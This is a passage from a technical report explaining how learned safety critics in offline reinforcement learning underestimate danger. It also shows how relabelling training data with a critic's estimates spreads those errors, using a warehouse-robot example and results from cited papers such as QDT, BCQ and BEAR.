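# When learned safety critics relabel their own training data, and how their errors compound

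## What does it mean for a critic to relabel its own training data?

A safety critic is a learned model that estimates how much harm an action, or a longer stretch of behaviour, will cause. Engineers build critics because measuring harm directly is slow and expensive, since somebody has to watch the footage or something has to break. Once they have a critic, they can run it over millions of unchecked records and use its estimates as though they were measurements to train the next controller or the next version of the critic. Relabelling is the step of adding a critic's estimates to a dataset as labels, or replacing existing labels with them.

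If the critic is wrong about some kind of danger, training on its own labels may correct the mistake, leave it unchanged or make it worse. The outcome depends on how the labels feed into later training and on whether the data ever includes information from outside the critic. Much of the relevant research is about rewards, image classes or text, and applying it to safety costs is an inference that needs separate justification.

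### The constrained decision problem

This report uses terms from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving scores. At each step, the system is in some state (its situation), takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that records progress on the task. The policy is the rule or model that chooses the actions. Safety work adds a second number at each step, the cost, which records harm or a broken safety rule, with higher numbers being worse. An episode is one run from start to finish, a trajectory is the record of that run, and the budget is the largest total cost an episode may have.

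For example, a robot might carry boxes around a warehouse. Its state is its position, speed, load and camera view, and its actions are steering and speed commands. It receives a reward for each box it delivers. A collision has a cost of 10, and every other step has a cost of 0. The cost budget is 5 per episode, so a single collision exceeds it.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard statement of the problem:

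$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] \text{ over } \pi, \text{ while keeping } \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \le \kappa$$

Here π is the policy, R and C are the total reward and total cost of a trajectory it produces, and κ is the budget. 𝔼 is the average over all the trajectories the policy would produce. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget.

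Because the formula averages cost over episodes, a warehouse robot that hits something in every second episode, with an expected cost of 5, satisfies it exactly even though half its episodes are over budget. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) defines a trajectory as unsafe when its own total cost exceeds the budget, and a policy as safe when its expected cost stays within the budget. For rare and serious accidents, the number of unsafe episodes is usually more informative than the expected cost.

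In the offline version of the problem, the learner trains only on a fixed dataset, collected earlier by other policies (often unknown ones), and takes no actions of its own. This is attractive for safety because a half-trained robot never has to move among the shelves, but it also means the learner cannot test a doubtful estimate by acting on it.

Liu and colleagues explain why errors about cost do more damage here than errors about reward. Adding the same amount to every policy's estimated reward doesn't change which policy is best. But a cost estimate is compared with a fixed limit, so even a small underestimate can let an unsafe policy through. Overestimates also do harm, because they make the policy overly cautious.

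### Cost models, cost critics and true labels

The formula requires a cost for every step in the data, but real logs often lack these costs. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) describes the usual situation, in which no safety instruments were running when the data was recorded and asking experts to annotate every step afterwards is impractical at scale. In the paper's setting, the only safety label on an unsafe trajectory marks the point where it stopped and doesn't show which earlier action caused the trouble.

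Two estimators can fill the gap. A cost model estimates the cost of a single step, while a cost critic estimates the cost-to-go, which is the total cost from the present step to the end of the episode. If the warehouse robot is three metres from a closed glass door and moving too fast to stop, a perfect cost model would return 0 because the robot has not hit the door yet. A perfect cost critic would return 10 because the cost-to-go includes the coming collision.

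In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) build both a cost model and a separate cost critic. They start with 50 trajectories known to be bad and a much larger set of mixed quality, with all cost labels removed. The cost model learns to give the bad trajectories a higher total cost than those in the mixed set, then assigns a cost to every step in the mixed set. The cost critic learns cost-to-go from those assigned costs. The cost model recovered the true totals on three of six simulated tasks and only partly recovered them on the other three. The researchers also warn that the policy may not learn to avoid an important kind of bad behaviour if the bad trajectories don't include it.

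*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn from their own experience, defines a critic as a function that predicts future reward, but notes that some researchers use the word for any component that scores behaviour. The broader sense suits this subject better, so "critic" without a qualifier will cover learned estimators of cost or reward.

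A true label comes from somewhere other than the critic, such as the environment, a measurement or a careful human check. It can be as simple as one bit. Haroon and Fleming use 200 yes-or-no verdicts, each on whether an episode exceeded its budget. Their learned safety score comes from comparisons of which of two clips looks safer. Comparisons give an order but no magnitudes, so the score can rank the warehouse robot's episodes from worst to best without establishing where the budget of 5 falls in that ranking. The verdicts supply that missing information. In their experiments the verdicts come from a simulator's cost function, so they contain no human error. A tired reviewer watching warehouse footage would make some mistakes, but for different reasons than the critic, and true labels are valuable mostly because of this independence.

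A pseudo-label is a label that a model produced and that the next stage of training uses as if it were true.

### Three kinds of pipeline

To relabel data in one pass, engineers train a critic on a small labelled part of the data, use it to label the rest, and train a policy on the result. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) did this in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* with a method called ORIL. For one simulated task, in which a robot arm inserts an object, they had 8,000 logged episodes and treated 189 successful ones as demonstrations. They trained a reward model to tell states in the demonstrations from states in the unlabelled remainder, correcting for the successes that the remainder also contained. They then used the model to assign a reward to every step in the log and trained a policy on those rewards with a standard offline learner.

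A reward model that labels the same data it learned from can become overconfident, so Żołna and colleagues trained theirs on only half of the unlabelled episodes. The quality of the labels made a large difference to the policy's performance. On a sliding task, the policy scored 214 with learned rewards, 312 with true rewards, and 58 with a crude rule that gave every demonstration step a 1 and everything else a 0.

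In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) retrained pairs of reward models on each other's labels, with each model labelling the half of the data it had not learned from. They found that an imperfect reward model can still produce a useful policy. This is encouraging for rewards but applies only partly to costs, because a cost estimate has to stay within a fixed budget.

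**Bootstrapping.** In this kind of pipeline, engineers train a critic on targets computed partly from its own predictions. Burnwal and colleagues train their cost critic this way, towards the target

$$y = \hat{c}(s,a) + \gamma\,\hat{Q}(s',\pi(s'))$$

where ĉ is the cost model's estimate for the present step, s′ is the next state, and Q̂ is a slightly older copy of the cost critic, applied to the action the policy would take there. The factor γ, 0.99 in their experiments, gives later costs a little less weight. The appeal is that the critic can learn from single steps without waiting to see how an episode ends. The weakness is visible in the same formula. If the critic puts the cost-to-go just in front of the glass door at 1 when it is really 10, the target for the step before that is about 1 as well.

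The targets usually exist only for a moment during training, so "relabelling" may seem an odd word for this. *QT-Opt* (2018), a large robot-grasping project, relabels data more literally, by storing the targets. A separate process computes them from lagging copies of the critic and writes them to a "train buffer", from which the current critic learns. At full scale, this process ran on up to 1,000 machines.

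*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) combines bootstrapping with relabelling in the everyday sense. A teacher compares pairs of short clips of the robot's behaviour, and a reward model learns from the answers. Each time the reward model changes, the system replaces the rewards in all its stored experience with new ones. A second estimator then learns long-run reward from the relabelled experience by bootstrapping. In simulated locomotion tasks, 1,400 comparisons were enough to match a learner that received the true reward.

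PEBBLE's reward model learns from the teacher rather than from its own output, so the next update can correct a wrong stored reward if the teacher has answered a question relevant to it. The bootstrapped estimator learns from its own estimates, and those rewards are its only source of outside information.

**Repeated rounds.** A round is one pass of labelling or generating data and then training on it. When rounds repeat, the models trained in one round generate or label the data for the next. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind, RECAP, which the company Physical Intelligence used to teach robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso.

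1. The robots attempt the task. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
2. A value function (a critic for reward) learns from all the data so far to predict how many steps remain until success, with a heavy penalty for failure.
3. The system compares what followed each action with what the value function had predicted. The difference is the action's advantage, and the system marks the action positive if the advantage passes a threshold and negative if it does not.
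4. The policy trains on all the data with these marks as an extra input. At run time, operators set the input to positive.

The improved policy then collects the next batch. After two rounds of 300 laundry attempts each, the number of items folded per hour had risen by half. Box assembly slowed after its first round but reached about double its starting rate after the second.

RECAP's loop is not closed, because humans judge success in every round and the value function learns from how episodes actually ended, without bootstrapping. Both features limit how far a mistake can spread. Amin and colleagues also restart both models from the same pretrained checkpoint each time, which they found helps avoid drift.

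Later work shows how rough these labels can be. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a case study of a chess-playing robot arm, reports that RECAP-style labelling marked 72% of the frames in successful attempts as positive, and 48% of the frames in failed ones. Some of the positive labels in failed attempts are surely correct, because a failed attempt can contain many good movements. But policies trained on these labels succeeded 29 to 32% of the time, compared with 32% for plain imitation. A larger value function memorised its training episodes and did no better than chance on new ones.

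*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots that uses RECAP as a point of comparison, labels frames above the 70th percentile of advantage as positive, so three frames in ten count as good whatever the dataset contains. A relative label may be enough for improving speed, but it cannot show whether an episode stayed within a budget.

Real systems mix these designs. ORIL's policy training includes a bootstrapped critic, and PEBBLE's robot keeps gathering new experience as its reward model changes.

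### Blind spots and their three fates

Every critic makes errors, but many are harmless because the overestimates and underestimates largely cancel. A blind spot is a kind of case that the critic always gets wrong in the same direction. The warehouse robot's critic has a blind spot for glass doors. Suppose its training data contain many collisions with shelves and pallets but almost none with glass, so it estimates the cost of driving into a glass door at 1 when the true cost is 10.

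Robot reward models in current use have blind spots much like this one. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three of them on videos of real robots. In one video, the robot was told to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid knocked into the bowl, but all three models gave high and rising rewards throughout. The models agreed with human rankings 72 to 77% of the time on simple pick-and-place tasks, but only 52 to 62% of the time on tool use, where guessing would give 50%. Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which contain few failures because failures are expensive to stage and researchers tend to filter them out. Although these models estimate reward rather than cost, giving a collision too high a reward is the counterpart of estimating its cost too low.

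Suppose the warehouse critic filters a log of 1,000 episodes (the numbers here are invented). In 10 of them, the robot drives into a glass door, and nobody recorded the impacts. The critic assigns each of these 10 a cost of 1, so they all pass as within the budget of 5. Three things can then happen to the blind spot.

- *Correction.* Safety staff check some of the episodes that passed, find an impact and enter a cost of 10. The retrained critic now puts glass-door collisions at 6. That is still wrong by 4, but it is over the budget, so the filter drops those episodes, and the next 1,000 contain 2 collisions with glass.
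- *Persistence.* The new policy imitates the filtered log as it stands, and the next 1,000 episodes again contain about 10.
- *Amplification.* The aisle with the glass doors is a shortcut. A policy trained to deliver boxes quickly at low predicted cost uses it more often, and the next 1,000 episodes contain 50.

In the amplification case, the critic's error at each door is 9 in both rounds, but the policy runs into that error more times in the second. If the critic also retrains on its own labels, the error itself may grow or become harder to correct, which pseudo-label researchers call confirmation bias. Luo and colleagues describe this problem in robots, where training can reinforce a mistaken judgement of success that the robot then acts on.

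Distinguishing these outcomes requires true labels. The critic labels every glass-door episode as within budget in both rounds, although 10 actually exceed the budget in the first round and 50 in the second. Even the true average cost would not reveal the problem in the amplification case, since 50 collisions in 1,000 episodes give an average cost of 0.5 per episode, far below the budget of 5.

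## Why do critics trained on fixed data tend to underestimate danger?

The warehouse critic estimates the danger of a glass-door collision at 1 instead of 10 because its training data contain almost no glass. Gaps in the data can make an estimate too high or too low, but the estimates for the actions a policy takes tend to be too low, because the policy chose those actions partly for their low estimates. Researchers first worked this out for rewards, where the same process makes estimates too high, and most of the careful experiments are still about rewards.

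### How reward estimates become too high

Much of this research concerns Q-learning, a method that trains a critic to estimate the total future reward of taking an action in a given state. For each recorded step, the critic learns towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')$$

where r is the reward just received. This is bootstrapping as before, except that the target uses whichever next action has the highest estimate.

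Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed what the maximum does to noisy estimates. Suppose the critic's errors average zero, so that its estimates are too high as often as they are too low. The highest estimate will still usually be one of those that are too high. If n actions are equally good and their errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is too high by an average of

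$$\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With five actions, that is two-thirds of ε. This effect is called maximisation bias. It shrinks when one action is clearly better than the rest, because noise then rarely changes which action has the highest estimate. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected the bias to be small in games, where few moves are good, and large in navigation, where several movements often lead to equally good places.

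Bootstrapping then makes the inflated estimate part of the target for the step before, where another maximum adds its own error. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that on a 60-step path with five actions at each step and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, Q-learning could be expected to fail if ε exceeded 0.0094. They also tested six kinds of estimator on a simulated robot that had to steer around an obstacle. Even with the best of the six, learning failed completely once the discount factor γ reached 0.98. One of the weaker estimators often gave values too high by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

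A learner that keeps acting has some protection against overrating an action, because it will try the action, receive a lower reward than it predicted and reduce its estimate. A learner with a fixed dataset can't do this. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call the resulting errors extrapolation error. These errors can arise because the data may contain nothing like the action, or too few examples to show how often each outcome follows it. They can also arise because training weights each case by how common it is in the data, which may have little to do with how often the new policy will encounter it.

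The experiments used a simulated hopping robot and a standard learning algorithm. In one, two learners trained at the same time on the same data, but only one of them controlled the robot that produced it. The learner that didn't control the robot did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the other's stayed stable. Training on an expert's data didn't solve the problem either. The learner soon switched to actions the expert had never taken, because the critic had extrapolated high values to them.

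In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019), Kumar, Tucker and colleagues found the same pattern with a different algorithm and a simulated running robot. After training on expert data, the policy earned negative returns while the critic predicted very large positive ones, and a larger dataset did not help. Standard methods often did well on data from a policy that acted at random. Random data include every kind of action, so the critic can learn from mistakes that expert data do not contain.

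Both groups responded by limiting which actions the critic has to evaluate. Fujimoto and colleagues' method, BCQ, trains a second model to propose actions resembling those in the data, adjusts them slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value. On every task they tried, it matched or beat the policy that collected the data. Kumar and colleagues thought BCQ was too restrictive, because it often did little more than imitate. Their method, BEAR, aims to rule out only the actions that the original policy was very unlikely to take. The new policy can choose freely among the rest, regardless of how often the original policy took each one. BEAR outperformed BCQ on data of middling quality. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) extended the comparison to Atari games, where methods that ignored extrapolation error did worse than the policy that generated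 the data.

### The same process lowers cost estimates

Unlike reward, cost tends to be underestimated, because the policy is trained to choose actions with low estimated cost. The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, and bootstrapping carries that underestimate back to earlier states.

Suppose the warehouse robot can get through a crowded aisle in ten ways, each with a true cost-to-go of 6, which is over the budget of 5, and that the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. The lowest of ten such errors averages about −1.54s. If s is 1, the lowest estimated cost therefore averages about 4.46, which is within the budget. Any one estimate has a 16% chance of falling below 5, but the lowest of the ten has an 82% chance.

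Real errors are rarely independent, because one network produces all ten estimates and makes similar errors on similar actions. This weakens the selection effect. If all ten errors were identical, taking the minimum would add no bias. But choosing a different action would not avoid an error that all ten share.

A policy that also seeks reward favors underestimated actions less directly. It picks the most rewarding action among those the critic rates as safe enough, and an action whose true danger is 6 can get that rating only if the critic has underestimated it. If the risky routes are also the fast ones, the policy will often choose them.

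The bias from a single choice may be tiny and still matter. A backup is one update of an estimate from the estimate at the next step. Suppose each backup makes the cost-to-go 0.05 too low, and the discount factor is 0.99. Each state then adds −0.05 to 99% of the bias it inherits from the next state, so the total bias B settles where

$$B = -0.05 + 0.99\,B, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad B = \frac{-0.05}{1-0.99} = -5$$

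The critic now estimates a true cost-to-go of 8 as 3, which is within the budget of 5. If ten actions were equally costly at every step, estimation errors with a standard deviation of about 0.03 would be enough to cause this. For scale, a collision costs 10.

The bias reaches its full −5 only in a long episode. With 20 steps left, it is only about −0.9, so the critic estimates 7.1 instead of the true 8. The estimate drops below 5 only when about 92 or more steps remain. The example is also close to a worst case, because the bias has the same sign and size at every step. Kumar and colleagues derived a general limit on a critic's total error, which is at most its newest error plus γ times the largest error it can inherit. If no update is off by more than 0.05, the total error can't exceed 5.

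In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the estimates of cost critics from two widely used safe-learning methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, with true costs averaged over 1,000 episodes. The critics consistently and significantly underestimated costs across several simulated environments.

Those methods were learning online, but the new data they collected evidently didn't remove the bias, at least during training. Correcting a cost critic this way is also undesirable because the robot has to have an accident to produce the data showing that an action is dangerous.

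### Why the level of a cost estimate matters

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* that errors in a reward critic do no harm as long as it still ranks actions correctly. Even when it gets the ranking wrong, the damage is often small. For example, if the critic swaps two routes worth 10.0 and 9.9, the robot loses 0.1 of reward.

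A critic that ranks routes correctly can still lead a policy to exceed its danger limit. Suppose the limit is 5 and three routes have true danger scores of 9, 7 and 5. If the critic underestimates each by 4, it scores them 5, 3 and 1, so all three appear to be within the limit when only the last one is. If the most dangerous route also earns the most reward, a policy that maximises reward within the limit will take it.

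The usual way of enforcing a budget makes this worse. Many methods use a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on cost that training raises when the estimated cost is above the budget and lowers when it is below. If the budget is 5 and the critic underestimates cost by 5, a policy whose true cost is 8 has an estimated cost of 3. The weight falls, and the policy takes more risks in exchange for reward until the estimate reaches 5. By then the true cost is 10, twice the budget. As long as more risk brings more reward, training pushes the true cost over the budget by the full amount of the critic's bias.

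Guo and colleagues point out that an offline learner depends on the cost critic even to detect a violation. An engineer training online could run the new policy for 100 episodes and count the collisions. In offline training, the only estimate of that policy's cost comes from the critic, which may be wrong.

Without a budget, cost estimates could tolerate as much error as reward estimates. An emergency controller that only has to find the safest available action, for example, just needs to rank the actions correctly.

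### What safe logs leave out

So far we have assumed that the critic's errors average zero and that the bias comes from selecting among them. In safety data, the critic's predictions may be biased towards zero cost even before any selection, because the logs contain so few accidents.

Suppose an accident happens once in every 2,000 episodes on average. A log of 1,000 episodes has a 61% chance of containing none, which would leave a critic trained on it with no examples of accidents to learn from. In the other 39% of cases, accidents look at least twice as common as they are. These errors would cancel out over many logs, but an engineer usually has only one, and it is more likely to understate the danger than to overstate it.

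Careful operators make the gap worse. A driver who always brakes for the glass door produces hundreds of records in which the robot approached the door and nothing happened. None of them shows what happens when it doesn't brake. To estimate the cost of not braking, a critic has to extrapolate from its nearest examples, which all have a cost of 0. Kumar and colleagues saw the reward version of this problem with expert data, but their experiments did not measure costs.

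Deliberately collecting the missing examples is often infeasible. For instance, Gao and colleagues note that sampling unsafe states in autonomous driving is prohibitively expensive.

### Evidence from offline safe reinforcement learning

Recent papers on offline safe learning often name cost underestimation as a problem, but they mostly report how far the trained policies exceed the cost limit, without comparing the critic's estimates with true costs. Guo and colleagues tested versions of BCQ and BEAR with a Lagrange multiplier added to control cost, as well as plain imitation of the dataset, which uses no critic. The table gives the costs for four simulated robots, scaled so that a score below 1 counts as safe.

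| Robot | Imitation | BCQ with multiplier | BEAR with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4.36 | 8.40 | 0.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 19.04 | 63.94 | 104.45 |
| Hopper | 12.14 | 14.92 | 124.05 |
| Walker2D | 5.38 | 0.07 | 0.80 |

On HalfCheetah, one of the two methods that used a cost critic had more than three times the cost of plain imitation, and the other had more than five times. Critics that underestimated danger could explain this, but so could an unstable multiplier. On Walker2D, both methods were safe and imitation was not. So neither method is reliable, and their failures can be very large.

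The imitation column also shows that these datasets are full of violations, since copying them leads to costs between 4 and 19 times the limit. A critic trained on them therefore has many examples of danger to learn from. Logs from a carefully run warehouse would contain far fewer, so we can learn little from the benchmark about rare accidents, where underestimation is likely to be worse.

Newer methods do better but still fail on some tasks. Guo and colleagues' own method, which adds a safety margin based on how much several cost critics disagree, stayed below 1 on all four robots. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the best method kept within a tight cost limit on six of seven tasks, and the second-best did so on five.

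Theoretical guarantees can also depend on critics not systematically underestimating danger. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a proof about expected cost that assumes errors in the cost estimates average zero. This may well be true over the logged actions, but it isn't true over actions that a policy selects because their estimated costs are low.

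*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents exploit gaps in logged data through over-optimistic estimates. It also warns that a policy can look safe over one or two steps while small, unobserved violations build up into a major failure. Similarly, the accumulated bias in the earlier example is almost invisible near the end of an episode but large a hundred steps earlier.

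### When the critic is too cautious

Some critics overestimate danger instead, often because a correction goes too far. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt proposed using one estimator to choose the best action and another to evaluate it, so that the evaluator's errors no longer influence the choice. He showed that this sometimes underestimates the maximum value. Applied to cost, the same design would sometimes overestimate the minimum and make the policy too cautious.

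BCQ gives most of the weight in its targets to the lower of two reward estimates, and Kumar and colleagues saw its values diverge downwards on a simulated walking robot. Underestimating rewards is too cautious, but the same rule used unchanged in a cost critic would favour the lower of two cost estimates and so tend to underestimate danger.

Discounting can also distort a safety estimate, and the direction depends on what the critic estimates. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies critics that give a guaranteed minimum probability of reaching a goal safely. Each step before the goal multiplies this minimum by γ. With a γ of 0.99, a route that always succeeds but takes 200 steps would get a guarantee of only about 13%, which makes it look dangerous. If the critic estimates cost, discounting makes danger look smaller. A collision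 with a cost of 10 that lies 100 steps ahead counts as only 3.7 now, which is within the warehouse budget.

A critic's errors also depend on which behaviour it evaluates. *V-OCBF* (2025) trains a score for how safe each state is. A score based on the average of what people did in the logs is too conservative, because it counts a state as unsafe when people handled it badly, even if a better action was available. Using the best imaginable action instead brings back extrapolation error, because the score then relies on actions that never appear in the data. The method is designed to fall between these two, scoring each state by the best outcome that the logged actions support.

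A critic can be so cautious that the policy becomes useless. In Guo and colleagues' tests, BEAR with a multiplier had a cost of zero on the Ant robot, but its return was lower than that of the worst episode in the dataset. CPQ, which deliberately assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions, had the same result on that robot.

Gao and colleagues argue that overestimating cost helps in regions that really are dangerous, because it keeps the policy away from them, but is harmful elsewhere. When they added a fixed constant to every cost estimate, the policy earned less reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

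Excess caution can also be hard to undo, even for a learner that is still collecting data. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined an earlier system in which a safety critic can overrule the policy that performs the task. The critic estimates how dangerous each state is under that policy, which is untrained at first and crashes often, so it marks many states as unsafe that a competent policy could handle. The system then keeps the robot out of those states and doesn't collect the data that would show they are safe. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a beginner who drives off a narrow road several times, concludes that narrow roads are dangerous and never practises on one again. They instead have the critic evaluate a separate policy trained only to avoid danger.

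## How does one wrong estimate spread through a relabelled dataset?

Bootstrapping spreads a critic's errors within the critic, but relabelling copies them into the dataset, where a policy trained later learns from them as if they had been observed. How many labels one bad estimate can change depends on the relabelling rule. The clearest documented case concerns rewards. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez, 2023) describes QDT, a method that improved policies on several tasks but made one policy much worse.

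### Joining the good parts of different episodes

QDT builds on the Decision Transformer, a policy that learns by imitation. Every step in the log has a return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. A neural network learns to predict the logged action from the recent states and their returns-to-go. At run time, the operator specifies a high return, and the network outputs the kind of action that preceded high returns in the log. Training this way avoids bootstrapping, but the policy has trouble doing better than the best episode in its data.

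Yamagata and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small path-finding task in which each step earns −1 and a move into a fail state earns −10. The logged episodes together cover the shortest route, but none follows it from start to finish. The episode with the best first move has a very low return, so a policy conditioned on a high return copies the other episode, including its slower start.

Q-learning solves this task easily because it updates one step at a time and combines information about a state from all the episodes. This lets it join good parts of different trajectories, which is called stitching. To give the Decision Transformer this ability, Yamagata and colleagues train a critic with Q-learning, use its estimates to revise the returns-to-go, and train the Decision Transformer on the revised data.

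The revision starts at the end of each episode, with a return-to-go of zero, and works backwards:

$$R_{t-1} \leftarrow r_{t-1} + \max\big(R_t,\ \hat V(s_t)\big)$$

Here r is the logged reward, R is the label, and V̂(s) is the critic's estimate of the learned policy's return from state s. If the log shows a return of 3 from some state onwards and the critic estimates that 8 was achievable, the rule uses 8. Each label depends on the one after it, so all earlier labels in that episode also rise by 5, unless another estimate raises them further.

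Yamagata and colleagues replace a logged return only when the critic's estimate is higher, because critics are often inaccurate in long episodes with few rewards. Their critic uses conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimates for actions missing from the data and is meant never to overestimate a state's value. If it never does, any estimate above the logged return is closer to the achievable return. For example, if the achievable return is 10, an estimate of 8 is a better label than a logged 3. But an estimate of 18 would also replace the 3, even though it is further from 10.

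The method therefore depends on the critic's estimates being lower bounds. *Maximum-Entropy Regularized Decision Transformer with Reward Relabelling for Dynamic Recommendation* (2024), which applies the same backward rule to recommender systems, lists the difficulty of confirming this as a potential concern.

### Gains in mazes

Yamagata and colleagues tested QDT on mazes designed to require stitching. The table gives scores for mazes where the only reward is at the goal, on a scale where 100 matches an expert. Each entry is the mean and standard deviation over five training runs that differ only in their random seeds.

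| Maze | Decision Transformer | QDT | QDT with discounting | CQL alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 31.0 ± 21.3 | 57.3 ± 8.2 | 82.9 ± 8.8 | 94.7 ± 23.1 |
| Medium | 8.2 ± 4.4 | 13.3 ± 5.6 | 48.5 ± 9.4 | 41.8 ± 13.6 |
| Large | 2.3 ± 0.9 | 31.0 ± 19.8 | 62.0 ± 13.4 | 49.6 ± 8.4 |

Relabelling helped in all three mazes, most of all in the large one. It made no clear difference in an open arena, where there is little to stitch.

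The basic version of QDT still did worse than CQL alone. Yamagata and colleagues trace much of this gap to the discount factor. The critic discounts future rewards but the logged returns are undiscounted, so the critic's estimates often fall below the logged returns and the relabelling rule discards them. Discounting the labels as well brought QDT roughly level with CQL, although the large maze needed a different discount factor from the other two mazes.

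QDT's advantage over CQL is that it should also work where Q-learning fails, because it can fall back on the logged returns.

### The walker2d failure

Yamagata and colleagues tested this on simulated robots with delayed rewards. The robot receives its total reward only at the end of the episode, so the critic has to carry a single number back through every step. Safety data often has the same form, with a long run of zeros and then a collision.

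These are the scores on the medium-replay datasets, which contain episodes from agents of varying skill.

| Robot | CQL alone | Decision Transformer | QDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 7.7 ± 5.9 | 50.8 ± 14.3 | 38.7 ± 26.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 7.8 ± 6.9 | 33.0 ± 4.8 | 32.8 ± 7.3 |
| Walker2D | 3.2 ± 1.7 | 51.6 ± 24.6 | 29.6 ± 15.5 |

CQL failed on all three robots. On HalfCheetah, relabelling with its critic did no harm, probably because most of the critic's estimates were below the logged returns and the relabelling rule discarded them. On Walker2D, relabelling cut the score from 51.6 to 29.6. Yamagata and colleagues found that the critic had overestimated the value of most states in that dataset, so the rule had replaced correct returns with inflated ones.

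The scores alone are weak evidence of a real failure, because they come from only five seeds and vary widely. The 22-point drop is about 1.7 times its standard error. The inflated values are stronger evidence, and so is a comparison with the same robot when it received its rewards at every step, which made values easier for the critic to estimate. In that setting, the Decision Transformer scored 60.2 and QDT 58.2, so relabelling did little harm.

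CQL has a setting that controls how strongly it lowers its estimates. Raising it from 5 to 100 increased QDT's score on Walker2D to 46.9 ± 13.8. This is still below the 51.6 without relabelling, but the gap is much smaller than the spread between seeds, so the higher setting may have repaired nearly all of the damage or much less.

An engineer with only a fixed dataset would have had trouble finding this repair. Yamagata and colleagues assumed they could choose such settings by running policies in the simulator, and they acknowledge that a truly offline method could not do this.

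They also point out that Q-learning methods tend to focus more on the differences between actions than on the overall level of the estimates. Relabelling copies that level into the data, so, as with a cost budget, ranking the actions correctly isn't enough. A critic that is good enough for choosing actions may therefore be too inaccurate for relabelling.

### The same rule for costs

For cost, lower is better, so the mirror image of QDT's rule keeps the smaller number:

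$$C_{t-1} \leftarrow c_{t-1} + \min\big(C_t,\ \hat C(s_t)\big)$$

Here c is the logged cost of a step, C is the cost-to-go label, and Ĉ is the cost critic's estimate. This illustrative rule, made by replacing reward with cost, shows what happens when a method that searches for the best achievable outcome uses a critic that underestimates danger.

Suppose the warehouse robot drives for six steps and hits a glass door on the last one, which has a cost of 10. The other steps have no cost, so the logged cost-to-go is 10 at every step.

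| Step | Logged cost-to-go | Critic's estimate | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 6 (collision) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The critic makes one serious underestimate, a 2 at step 4. The rule leaves the label of step 4 at 10 but carries the 2 back to steps 1, 2 and 3. The critic's estimate of 10 at step 3 is correct, but it can't undo the change because it is larger than 2. The overestimates at steps 2 and 5 have no effect for the same reason. If the robot had driven for 300 steps before the bad estimate, all 300 would have a label of 2.

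The budget is 5, so the approach to the glass door now looks like safe driving. A policy trained on these labels will learn from the approach as an example of how to keep the cost within budget.

A label of 2 could be an improvement over 10. If the robot still had room to brake at step 4, the collision resulted from a later mistake, and stitching should find a low cost-to-go. If the robot was already going too fast to stop, the right label was 10. Comparing 2 with 10 is not enough to tell an avoidable collision from an error by the critic.

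The rule also discards high estimates that are correct. Suppose that in another episode the robot speeds towards a closed glass door and somebody happens to open it just in time, so the logged cost is 0. The critic may rightly estimate a cost-to-go of 9 for driving like this, but the rule keeps the 0.

Discounting is more dangerous here than in QDT. It lowers the estimates, which led to fewer replacements in QDT but leads to more when the estimates are of costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rule would replace the logged 10 with less than 5 once the collision is 69 or more steps away, even if the critic were perfect.

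One detail of QDT would limit the damage slightly. Yamagata and colleagues feed the network short stretches of each episode, and within each stretch they take the last label and recalculate the others from it using the logged rewards. If engineers did the same with costs, steps before the bad estimate would get their true label of 10 in stretches that ran past it, and a label of 2 in stretches that ended before it. With stretches of 20 steps, only the 19 steps before the bad estimate would ever appear with the right label.

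### Random errors add up as well

The rule can produce labels that are far too low even when the critic has no blind spot. Applying it repeatedly gives the label at step t directly:

$$C_t = \min\Big(C_t^{\text{log}},\ \min_{k>t}\big[c_t + \dots + c_{k-1} + \hat C(s_k)\big]\Big)$$

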